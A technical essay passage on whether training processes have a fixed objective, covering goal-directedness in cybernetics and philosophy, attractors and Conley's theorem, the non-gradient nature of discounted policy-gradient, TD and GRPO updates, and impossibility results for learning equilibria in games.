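On the fifth view, the goal of a process is just the state, or small set of states, that it reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. For example, the actor and critic returned to the rewarded button after the rewards were swapped. A process can have a goal in this sense even if no one has written a loss for it as a whole and its updates don't follow the gradient of any function.

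### Feedback and final conditions

The view is older than machine learning. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Although the device was unsuccessful, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and a goal.

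In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement, however orderly, has no particular final condition. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining error controls the next movement. Gradient descent works like this near a minimum, since the slope points back towards the minimum and shrinks as the parameters approach it.

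The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Plasticity means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means compensating for disturbances. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives the example of a falcon hunting in a field, which shows both. Gerd Sommerhoff had already framed the idea in terms of what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For example, if the prey had swerved, the falcon would have swerved too and still caught it.

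The biologist Daniel McShea keeps Nagel's two marks and explains them. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. A sea turtle can find the beach where it hatched because the earth's magnetic field surrounds it wherever the currents take it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) stresses that none of this requires intention. In training, the update field similarly gives a direction at every setting of the parameters. But the xy game also has such a field, which only moves the players in circles.

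### Attractors and basins

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* extends this tradition to computation. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations, starting from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate with 3 while the program runs, it still ends at 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after such a change. Flint describes the program as recovering from any number, but some numbers lie outside the basin of 1.414. From −1 the program settles at −1.414, from 0 it never moves, and from 30 the estimates grow without limit.

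In the mathematics of dynamical systems, Flint's target set is an attractor, a set of states that draws in every trajectory starting near it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, give the formal condition. A set A is an attractor if it has a neighbourhood U with

ω(U) = A

where ω(U) contains the states that trajectories from U still come arbitrarily close to, however long we wait. The basin is the set of all starting points from which the process ends up at A.

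One way to prove that a process settles is to find a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that never rises along a trajectory. If no trajectory leaves some closed and bounded region, and the function falls everywhere in that region except at one resting point, then every trajectory in the region approaches that point.

### Progress without a potential

Adding a little damping to the xy game gives

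x′ = −εx − y
y′ = x − εy

where a prime marks a rate of change and ε is a small positive number. These are the dynamics of two players who do gradient descent on the losses ½εx² + xy and ½εy² − xy. The field's Jacobian still isn't symmetric, so there is no potential. The squared distance from the centre nevertheless changes at the rate

2xx′ + 2yy′ = 2x(−εx − y) + 2y(x − εy) = −2ε(x² + y²)

because the two xy terms cancel. The squared distance therefore shrinks as e^(−2εt), at a relative rate of 2ε.

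With ε = 0.1, each lap around the centre cuts the squared distance to the centre to 28% of its previous value. The players move at about 84 degrees to the direction in which it falls fastest, but they still get closer to the centre at every moment. Their own losses don't show this progress. Starting from (1, 0), player 1's loss rises from 0.05 to about 0.45 in the first eighth of a lap.

The process also recovers from disturbances. If something pushes the players from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0), they take a little over two laps to get back to a radius of 0.5, and they still settle at the same point. Without damping, the same push would move them permanently from a circle of radius 0.5 to one of radius 2.

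### A function for every process

In the 1970s, the mathematician Charles Conley proved a theorem that seems to fully support this view. As Milionis and colleagues state it, every continuous flow on a compact space has a continuous function V that decreases along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. A region of parameter space is compact if it is closed and bounded, like a disc that includes its edge.

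A state is chain recurrent if the process can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Starting from that state, we let the process run, nudge it, let it run again, and so on. Some such sequence must lead back to the starting state, however small we require the nudges to be and however long we require each run to last. Milionis and colleagues compare the nudges to a computer's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to convince us that we are on a cycle.

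In the damped game, only the centre passes this test. With ε = 0.1, players who start at distance 1 are at distance 0.37 after 10 units of time, and nudges of 0.01 can't return them to distance 1. V therefore falls everywhere except at the centre.

The theorem's generality also counts against the view, because if every such process has a function of this kind, having one doesn't show that a process has a goal. In pure rotation on a disc, every state lies on a cycle or at the centre, so every state is chain recurrent. Tiny outward or inward nudges after each lap can lead from any circle to any other, so the whole disc is one connected piece. V is therefore constant over the disc and ranks no state above another.

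This refutes the claim that a process has a goal whenever some function falls along its path, but not a narrower claim, because processes differ in where V falls and in which states remain once it stops falling. In the damped game only a single point remains, while in pure rotation the whole disc does. Flint's requirement that the target be small makes a similar distinction when applied to the universe as a whole. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises under the second law of thermodynamics, so minus the entropy behaves like a Lyapunov function. But nearly all possible configurations of the universe are close to maximum entropy, so Flint counts the universe as an extremely weak optimizing system at most.

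The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining set is desirable, and Milionis and colleagues prove that in some games no dynamics can have exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent set. The theorem also covers only fixed, deterministic rules. It can cover a pool of past opponents if we count the stored policies as part of the state, but random batches and a reward that changes on a schedule need a different treatment.

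### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent. Few people would say that it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and works through a series of attempts to solve it, most of them based on Nagel's suggestion that independent variables must govern a goal-directed system:

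- Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the marble. It still admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature.
- Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but admits a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet.
- Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum. It also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.
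- Requiring the system's own structure to produce the balance admits the speed governor on a steam engine, which stops working when someone disconnects it. But a bowl also stops returning its marble when someone shatters it.

Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity will help and that what is missing is value. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, but nobody benefits from the marble's return. Nagel himself left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, in a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*.

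*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) adds the physical condition that the attractor must be far from equilibrium. This excludes a marble at rest but not a living body, which needs a constant supply of energy. The condition doesn't distinguish between training runs, because a computer draws power whether its parameters are converging or circling.

McShea and Flint accept the marble as a minimal case. Babcock and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and put a marble in a bowl near the bottom of the scale. Flint imagines a ball in a valley, then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it from rolling down, so the system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance. A small change to the robot's memory could also give it a different target, whereas changing where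 the ball settles without the robot would require a new valley. Training is closer to the robot in this second respect, since changing one line of reward code can change where a run ends.

The marble example matters less to the question of a fixed objective than to the philosophy of purpose. Gravity and friction lower a fixed function, the marble's energy, and that is all an objective has to involve in the sense used here. The example is a problem only for someone who wants to infer, from the fact that a training process settles, that it has a goal in the way a woodpecker does.

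### Goals missed and goals never reached

Some processes seem to aim at a state they never reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, corrects too strongly, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Tugby calls such cases the problem of failure. They are a problem for the view that a goal is whatever a system settles into, because that view implies that a system that never settles has no goal.

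The damped game behaves like this machine when the players take large steps, as the game with a weak pull and a strong rotation did. With ε = 0.1, simultaneous steps of 0.1 bring the players closer to the centre, but steps of 0.3 make them spiral outwards, even though the losses and the update field are the same.

The usual fix is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it, which suggests that the cat is after mice. But if a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for that too, though it wasn't crouching there for cream. The cat might also abandon a mouse for some salmon, even though it had been waiting for a mouse. Tugby doubts that anyone can say which circumstances count without either allowing new counterexamples or making the account trivial.

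Researchers can examine a training run by restarting it from a saved copy with altered parameters, but they have to decide what else they may alter. Smaller steps would bring the diverging players to the centre, and a little damping would do the same for players in pure rotation. A test that allows changes to the update rule would therefore give both processes the same goal. Defenders of this view do better to allow changes only to the state and accept that the diverging run has no goal, even though a run with the same losses and smaller steps would have one.

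A process can also settle in a place that nobody wanted. Bedau points out that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal, because it is persistent with respect to the wrong state. When the bank retrained its model on customers' reactions, the model settled at 4/3 although the best model was at 2, so on this view 4/3 was the goal. This description is useful, and it may predict the next model better than the bank's intentions do. But it implies that training cannot fail by settling in the wrong place. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the standard of error in an organism's maintenance of itself, and treat its goals as temporary attractors inside that larger process. Ordinary training has no comparable need to maintain itself, so its standard of error has to come from outside, usually from its designers.

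### Many functions for one destination

Even when a process settles at a single point, its dynamics don't determine a single function to call the objective. In the damped game with ε = 0.1, x² + y² falls along every path to the centre, and so does x² + 1.2y². The two functions disagree about which states are better:

| State | x² + y² | x² + 1.2y² |
|---|---|---|
| (1.05, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.20 |

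The point (0, 1) is closer to the goal by the first measure, and (1.05, 0) is closer by the second. Both measures are lowest at the centre, so the end point is clear, but a researcher cannot use the dynamics alone to rank two unfinished versions of a program. Gradient descent also lowers more than one function, but its updates follow the slope of one of them, which identifies that function up to an added constant. Settling is therefore better evidence for an objective that sets a condition on the end state than for one that ranks every state.

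Where the process settles may depend on where it starts. In the driving game, a population with 60% of drivers on the left ends up entirely on the left, and one with 40% ends up entirely on the right. We can say that the process has two possible goals, or a single goal of everyone driving on the same side. Flint's definition allows the second description, because a target set may contain several resting points. But if we keep enlarging the target, we eventually learn very little from saying that the process has a goal. *Defining optimization* describes the opposite danger, that one could declare any system's exact outcome to be its target. Requiring a basin larger than the target prevents this, because a single path doesn't show where the system would have ended up from other starting points.

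### Cycles and chaos as destinations

An attractor can be a loop as well as a point. Suppose a process turns around the centre at a steady speed while its distance r from the centre changes at the rate r(1 − r²). From any start except the centre, r approaches 1, and it returns towards 1 after a push outwards or inwards. The circle of radius 1 is a stable limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths approach. If the process only rotated, r would stay constant, so nearby paths would not approach the circle.

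Flint's essay blurs this difference when it discusses satellites. It first excludes a satellite, because after a push it stays in its new orbit, but later gives it as an example of a limit cycle. The exclusion fits the definition. A pendulum clock meets Flint's definition because it restores the width of its swing after a gentle nudge, even though Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock's movement is purposeful.

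A limit cycle can count as an objective if the condition is to be on the loop. Because V is constant on the loop, this objective doesn't favor one part of it over another. If self-play settled into a loop through styles that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, the loop could be the goal under this view, but an engineer couldn't use that goal to choose which version to release.

With bounded parameters, a continuous process in two dimensions ends at resting points, in a cycle, or on a loop that joins resting points, because its trajectories can't cross. With three or more dimensions it can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow until prediction fails. A process that moves in separate steps gives a simpler example. Each state is an angle around a ring and a height above it, and each step doubles the angle and halves the height. The process reliably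 settles onto the ring, but never at any one point on it. After nine steps, two states that began a thousandth of a turn apart are about half a turn apart, and each has sunk to 1/512 of its original height.

Flint excludes billiard balls on a table because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. The ring passes the same test, provided that the target is the whole ring and not a particular point. Chaotic flows in continuous time can have attractors of this kind too. For descent into a single minimum and the other cases in this section, the criteria give these verdicts:

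| Criterion | Descent | Damped rotation | Pure rotation | Chaotic attractor, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a potential | Yes | No | No | No |
| A function that falls until the process settles | Yes, the loss | Yes, x² + y² | No, V is constant everywhere | Yes, but V is constant on the attractor |
| A final condition, as in Rosenblueth and colleagues | The minimum | The centre | None | None |
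| Recovery towards a small target, as in Flint | The minimum | The centre | None | The attractor as a whole, if it is small compared with its basin |

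## Whether the updates used in practice follow the gradient of anything

The case for a fixed objective in on-policy learning rests on the policy gradient theorem, but typical implementations use discounted advantages in the theorem's formula for undiscounted returns. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their October 2026 revision keeps this result but specifies more carefully which algorithms it covers.

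### The missing discount factor

The gradient of the expected discounted return is the average over episodes of

Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where t counts the steps of the episode and Q is the discounted return to expect after taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Discounting enters this formula twice. Inside Q, a reward counts for less the longer it arrives after the decision. The outer factor γᵗ makes the decision itself count for less the later it comes in the episode.

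Common implementations keep the discounting inside Q but drop the outer factor, γ^t. With γ = 0.99, that factor would give a decision at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first decision, and most practitioners care more than that about the later parts of an episode. They discount mainly to make the estimates less noisy.

Nota and Thomas tested the common update on a task with two decisions. The program first chooses whether to continue or stop. If it continues, it chooses whether to collect a reward of 1 or leave with nothing. It continues with probability σ(θ₁) and collects with probability σ(θ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The average update is then

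F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂))

The first entry contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first decision. The correct gradient of the discounted return would also have a γ in the second entry, from the outer factor.

If F were the gradient of a function, its Jacobian would be symmetric, so the derivative of the first entry with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁. These cross derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ by

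(1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, they are 0.05625 and 0.0625, a difference of 0.00625. The difference is positive for all parameter values when γ is below 1, so F is not a gradient in any region, however small.

Adding up the slopes along two routes also shows that F is not a gradient. Suppose F were the gradient of some function P, and we raised both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. With γ = 0.9, P would rise by 0.540 if we first raised the chance of continuing, and by 0.524 if we first raised the chance of collecting. But both routes start and end at the same points, so P would have to rise by the same amount along each.

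### Better returns without a potential

It doesn't follow that training in this example has no fixed objective. The undiscounted return is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and under small updates along F it changes at the rate

γ[σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)]² + [σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)]²

which is positive whenever γ is above zero. The updates therefore always raise the program's chance of getting the reward. This is a deduction from the formulas of Nota and Thomas, who note only in general that an update can increase an objective without equaling its gradient. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, F points just 3 degrees away from the gradient of the return.

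F is the gradient of the return with its first entry multiplied by γ, as if θ₁'s step size were 10% smaller than θ₂'s. The mismatch therefore arises because the two parameters learn at different speeds, as in the game with losses xy and 2xy, where one player learned twice as fast as the other.

### A potential that is the wrong objective

In the second example of Nota and Thomas, the program has a single parameter θ and goes left with the same probability p = σ(θ) in every state. At the first choice, the reward is 1 for left and −1 for right. At the second, left gives −2 and then 100, while right gives 2 and then −100. Always going left is best, since it gives the highest total reward, 99, and the higher first reward.

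With γ = 0, the code credits each choice only with the reward that immediately follows it. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to the average update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so the total is −2p(1 − p). This is negative for every θ, so training drives p towards zero. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, the lowest values any policy can get.

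Because there is only one parameter, this update is a gradient. The paper's formulas imply that it is the gradient of −2p, which equals the expected total of the first two rewards up to a constant. Training therefore has a potential function, which increases at every step while the return the designers wanted falls to its lowest possible value. Showing that an update is a gradient doesn't establish which function it improves.

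Nota and Thomas set the discount factor γ to 0 for simplicity, and they note that longer tasks can produce similar failures when γ is 0.99 or higher. Their example also depends on using the same policy in every state. They say the problem arises reliably when the program can't tell states apart or uses an approximation such as a neural network.

### What the common update leaves out

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how the common update relates to the undiscounted return. For any γ, that return can be written as

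J(θ) = Σ d(s) V(s)

where the sum runs over states, V(s) is the discounted return to expect from state s, and d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to it. Both d and V depend on the policy, so the gradient of J has two parts. The common update contains the part that comes from changes in V and leaves out the part that comes from changes in d. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) likewise observes that the update doesn't properly account for the policy's effect on which states it visits. The bank that retrained its model on the latest data made a similar omission.

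In the first example, the update omits the term (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) from its first entry, and adding it gives exactly the gradient of the return. In the second example, the omitted term is 200p(1 − p), which is 100 times as large as the update and has the opposite sign.

Nota proved that the missing part is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If designers raise γ towards 1 during training, so that 1 − γ shrinks at least in proportion to a suitably decreasing step size, the method has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return. However, the constant can be large because it grows with the number of states and the largest possible return. The proof also requires a limit on how sharply the policy's log-probabilities change with the parameters, and Nota concedes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this requirement.

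### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard form of bootstrapping, moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The update treats this target as fixed, and in general the average update is not the gradient of any function.

For example, a process might loop through three states, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with a separate estimate for each state and γ = 0.9. Raising the estimate for state 2 by 1 raises the target for state 1 by 0.9. A third of all updates are to state 1, so the average update to its estimate rises by 0.3. Raising the estimate for state 1 doesn't change the update for state 2, so the cross derivatives are 0.3 and 0. They would be equal if the average update were the gradient of a function. With small steps the estimates still converge to the correct values, and their squared distance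 from those values is a Lyapunov function.

Researchers often compute each estimate as a weighted sum of a few measurements of the state, called features. Nota and Thomas recount that TD learning then converges to a unique point, the projected Bellman fixed point, if the data come from the policy under evaluation, every state keeps recurring, and the features and step sizes meet standard conditions. At that point, the estimates are the best linear fit to the targets computed from those same estimates, much as the bank's stable model was the best fit to the data that resulted from using it. These estimates may not be the most accurate that the features allow, but their error is at most a multiple of the smallest error possible with those features, where the multiple depends on γ.

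TD learning with linear features therefore has an objective in the sense that its end state must satisfy a fixed condition. TD learning can diverge with nonlinear approximations such as neural networks. It can also diverge with linear features if the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, as in Leemon Baird's seven-state counterexample, which Murphy recounts.

### The papers behind eight popular algorithms

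To find out how well researchers understood the missing outer factor, Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a widely used code library. All eight algorithms omit the factor, and only one of the papers points this out.

Two of the papers make false claims about the update direction. The A3C paper calls it an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected discounted return, and the paper on ACKTR, a variant of A3C, states that it equals that gradient. Nota and Thomas also criticize the soft actor-critic (SAC) paper for overstating an earlier result when it says that such updates optimize average reward. They consider three more papers misleading to varying degrees.

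These errors don't show that all eight algorithms lack a potential. The theorem covers the average update summed over an episode, with data from the current policy and exact action values. SAC uses stored past experience, ACKTR rescales its gradient, and PPO takes several steps on a surrogate loss for a fixed batch, and that loss does have a gradient. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice and regard the precise reason as an open question.

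### Language-model training

Recent reinforcement learning for language models generally avoids the discounting problem by setting γ to 1, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) notes. The outer factor is then always 1, so dropping it changes nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that γ is set to 1 because training optimizes whole answers rather than individual tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a lower, gradually rising γ impractical for language models because the reward usually comes only at the end of an answer. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would count for about 0.00004 of its value at the first token.

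Other shortcuts in language-model training, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, raise the same question. Davis and Recht showed that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update is still the gradient of a fixed arcsine function. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same function and states the conditions: a single update per batch, no active clipping of the probability ratios, and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

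*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant of GRPO that weights each answer by an exponential function of its reward. With groups of two answers and three reward levels, the update has cross derivatives of −1/15 and 1/15. Because these differ, the update is not the gradient of any function. As the groups grow, however, the average update approaches the gradient of a fixed function, the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward.

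Ordinary GRPO has the same problem in small groups. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with groups of two and three possible answers worth 0, 1 and 3. When all three are equally likely, the average update is proportional to (−2, 0, 2), while the gradient of expected reward is proportional to (−4, −1, 5). This shows only that GRPO isn't following expected reward. But in a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, their average advantages are

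m₁ = −p₂ − p₃, m₂ = p₁ − p₃, m₃ = p₁ + p₂

With p₃ = 1 − p₁ − p₂, the derivative of m₁ − m₃ with respect to p₂ is −1, and that of m₂ − m₃ with respect to p₁ is 1. The two would be equal if the update were a gradient, so in this example GRPO doesn't follow the gradient of any function. In effect, each answer competes against another answer from the same policy, as in self-play.

Some methods also divide each answer's contribution by its length. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, proved that the average update is then the gradient of some function only if, at every setting of the parameters, the gradients of expected reward and expected inverse length are parallel or one of them is zero. The update can even lower the success rate. In one example, a policy fails in 100 steps 10% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and succeeds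 in 100 steps 80% of the time. The update strongly favours the short success, mostly at the expense of the long one, and the chance of failure rises slightly. This happens because the successes differ in length. If all successes had one length and all failures another, the update would raise the success rate.

In a larger simulated task, length-normalized training first moved against the gradient of return, lowering the average return from 0.855 to 0.851, but it finished at 0.971, compared with 0.955 without normalization. Schwab also found that when the baseline is a length-weighted average reward, the average update increases that same quantity, which is a fixed function but can differ from the success rate.

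The penalty for moving away from the original model is another source of error. Its intended form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the original model's. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates of it, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. In the table, r is the original model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's:

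| Estimate per token | Where it goes | Average gradient of the penalty | Training on current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log r | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| −log r | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| r − 1 − log r | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| r − 1 − log r | Loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

Both estimates are right on average, but differentiating a correct estimate doesn't necessarily give a correct gradient, because the data also depend on the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports the same mistake in several open-source projects. Shah and colleagues found that the correct version produced models that performed better, both on the kind of task used in training and on other kinds.

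GRPO's version of the penalty does not optimize the stated objective, but it may optimize another. For answers one token long, the formula of Shah and colleagues implies that the penalty's average gradient is exactly that of the KL divergence with the two models exchanged. For longer answers, the update leaves out the policy's effect on which partial answers come up, so this argument no longer identifies a function whose gradient the update follows.

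### Checking a particular algorithm

To determine whether a particular algorithm's updates follow a gradient, researchers would need its complete average update, including the effects of clipping, penalties, the source of the data and any rescaling by the optimizer. If the update depends on stored data or momentum, they have to treat those as part of the state.

Researchers can apply the cross-derivative test without computing the whole Jacobian. They pick two directions in parameter space, shift the parameters slightly along one, and measure the change in the update's component along the other. Then they swap the directions and repeat. If the two measurements reliably differ, the update isn't the gradient of any function near that point. Agreement at a few points doesn't show that the update is a gradient, because the Jacobian has to be symmetric everywhere.

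For most purposes, it is more useful to check whether the update points uphill on the stated objective, meaning that its inner product with the objective's gradient is positive. If it does throughout training, sufficiently small average updates improve this fixed objective, even if they are not the gradient of any function. The sign can be hard to measure. In the three-outcome example, the inner product is negative, and the unbiased estimator that Schwab proposes had the right sign 75% of the time with 32 sampled episodes and 95% of the time with 512.

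For right-or-wrong rewards, designers can instead choose the function to maximize first and derive the update from it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues do this by multiplying the estimated gradient of the success rate p by the slope of the chosen function at p. They also work backwards from existing methods, and find that multiplying GRPO's update by the fraction of wrong answers, a common way to emphasize hard questions, amounts to gradient ascent on arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) when groups are large.

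## Whether learning dynamics settle on equilibria at all

Game theorists have proved several theorems that every learning rule of some class fails to reach equilibrium in some game. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the rule, the game and what counts as convergence. If every rule fails in some game, it is hard to call equilibrium the objective of training that cannot reliably reach it. Defenders of the equilibrium view then have a weaker case for blaming the algorithm when plain self-play fails to lower exploitability.

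### Replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors

The replicator dynamic is a model of gradual learning that comes from evolutionary biology. The probability x_s of each move s changes at the rate

x_s × (payoff of s − average payoff)

so moves that do better than average become more common. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, describe it as the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each move's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff.

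Suppose a policy plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, with probabilities r, p and s. Its average payoff is 0, so

r′ = r(s − p)
p′ = p(r − s)
s′ = s(p − r)

The logarithms of the three probabilities change at the rates s − p, r − s and p − r, which add up to zero, so the product rps never changes. A policy that starts at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a product of 1/32, while the even mixture has a product of 1/27, so the policy circles the even mixture without ever reaching it. The probability of rock swings between 0.50 and 0.19, and exploitability swings between 0.27 and 0.13.

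The average over time does converge. After each lap log r returns to its starting value, and it changes at the rate s − p, so s and p must have equal averages over the lap. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each move averages one third.

With separate steps, the policy drifts outwards from its circle, because multiplicative weights lowers the product of the three probabilities at every step unless all three moves earn the same. Starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers the product by about 0.05%.

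### Poincaré recurrence

When two separate players learn rock-paper-scissors, the product of all six probabilities stays constant. Almost every path keeps returning close to its start, though it may not form a closed loop. This follows from Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem, as it does for the bounded, volume-preserving fields described earlier.

To see why, take a small cloud of starting points and follow it at regular intervals. Each later image of the cloud has the same volume, and a bounded region cannot hold infinitely many such images without overlap, so two of them must overlap. If we run the process backwards until the earlier image is the original cloud again, the two still overlap, so some points of the cloud return to it.

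The replicator dynamic preserves volume if we describe each player by the total payoff that each of its moves would have earned so far. These totals change at rates that depend only on the opponent's play, so the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal. In rock-paper-scissors, the totals also stay bounded. The product of the two players' six move probabilities is constant and no probability exceeds 1, so none can fall below that product. This limits how far apart a player's totals can get.

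This result shows that the latest policies don't settle anywhere, which counts against the view that the goal is where the process settles, at least for those policies. Like the circling players in the xy game, they also can't make lasting progress on any continuous function. The equilibrium view can still hold only for the average of the policies. Milionis and colleagues warn that averages can converge while play is periodic, recurrent, divergent or chaotic, so a good average is no evidence that the latest policy is good.

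### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved the best-known impossibility theorem about learning equilibria. The theorem covers only uncoupled learning rules, which let a player use everyone's current strategy and its own payoff function but not the other players' payoff functions. The rules must also be deterministic, smooth and fixed over time, and depend only on the current strategies.

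*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) goes through the proof. Three players sit in a circle and choose heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the next player. A player earns *a* for heads against tails, 1 for tails against heads, and 0 for a match, where *a* is close to 1 and may differ between players. A player is indifferent between heads and tails only if the next player chooses heads with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). All three players are indifferent at the only equilibrium.

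1. If every a is 1, all three players choose heads half the time at equilibrium.
2. If player 1's a rises to 1.1, player 2 must choose heads 52.4% of the time, while the other two stay at 50%.
3. Player 2 doesn't know player 1's payoffs, so it follows the same rule in both games. Its rule must therefore leave it at rest at 50%, at 52.4% and at every nearby value whenever the others are at 50%.
4. Player 2's rule thus does nothing to correct its own small deviations, and the same holds for the other players. The Jacobian at the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero.
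5. The theorem requires an equilibrium to attract nearby play at an exponential rate, which means that every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Such numbers can't add up to zero.

Therefore, no rule of this kind can work in every game of the family. The result counts against the equilibrium view in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, and it fits the view that only the players have goals. At equilibrium, player 2 has to play exactly the mixture that makes player 1 indifferent, but player 2's own payoff gives it no reason to do so. The restriction to a player's own payoffs makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. The theorem also doesn't apply to LOLA, which anticipates its opponent's next update, because LOLA uses the opponent's payoff function.

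### A loop of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their rules may use every player's payoffs and unlimited computation, but the next state must depend continuously, and without randomness, on the current state alone. Their theorem uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first, and the equilibria are in bold:

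| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **Bottom** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

From Top-Left we can go to Top-Right, Centre-Right, Centre-Middle, Bottom-Middle, Bottom-Left and back to Top-Left. At each step only one player changes its move, and every mixture of its old and new moves is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six edges. The space of all strategy pairs, which contains this loop, has no holes.

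No continuous process can eventually bring every starting point into a thin tube around the loop while keeping points already on the loop there. Such a process would carry a soap film stretched across the loop entirely into the tube, with the film's edge still running once around. But a film inside the tube can't span the hole in the middle, so it would have to tear, and a continuous process can't tear it.

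The theorem is that no continuous, memoryless, deterministic process has exactly these equilibria as its long-run set (formally, its chain recurrent set). The equilibria form a loop only because of a coincidence in the payoffs, since almost all games have finitely many equilibria. But Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these form a thickened ring that keeps its hole for every ε below 0.09. The hole also remains when the payoffs change slightly, so the approximate theorem covers a set of games with positive volume.

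This extension rules out processes whose long-run set is exactly the set of approximate equilibria, but not processes that always end at one of them. The obstacle can't arise in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, because their equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole.

### How much depends on the definition of convergence

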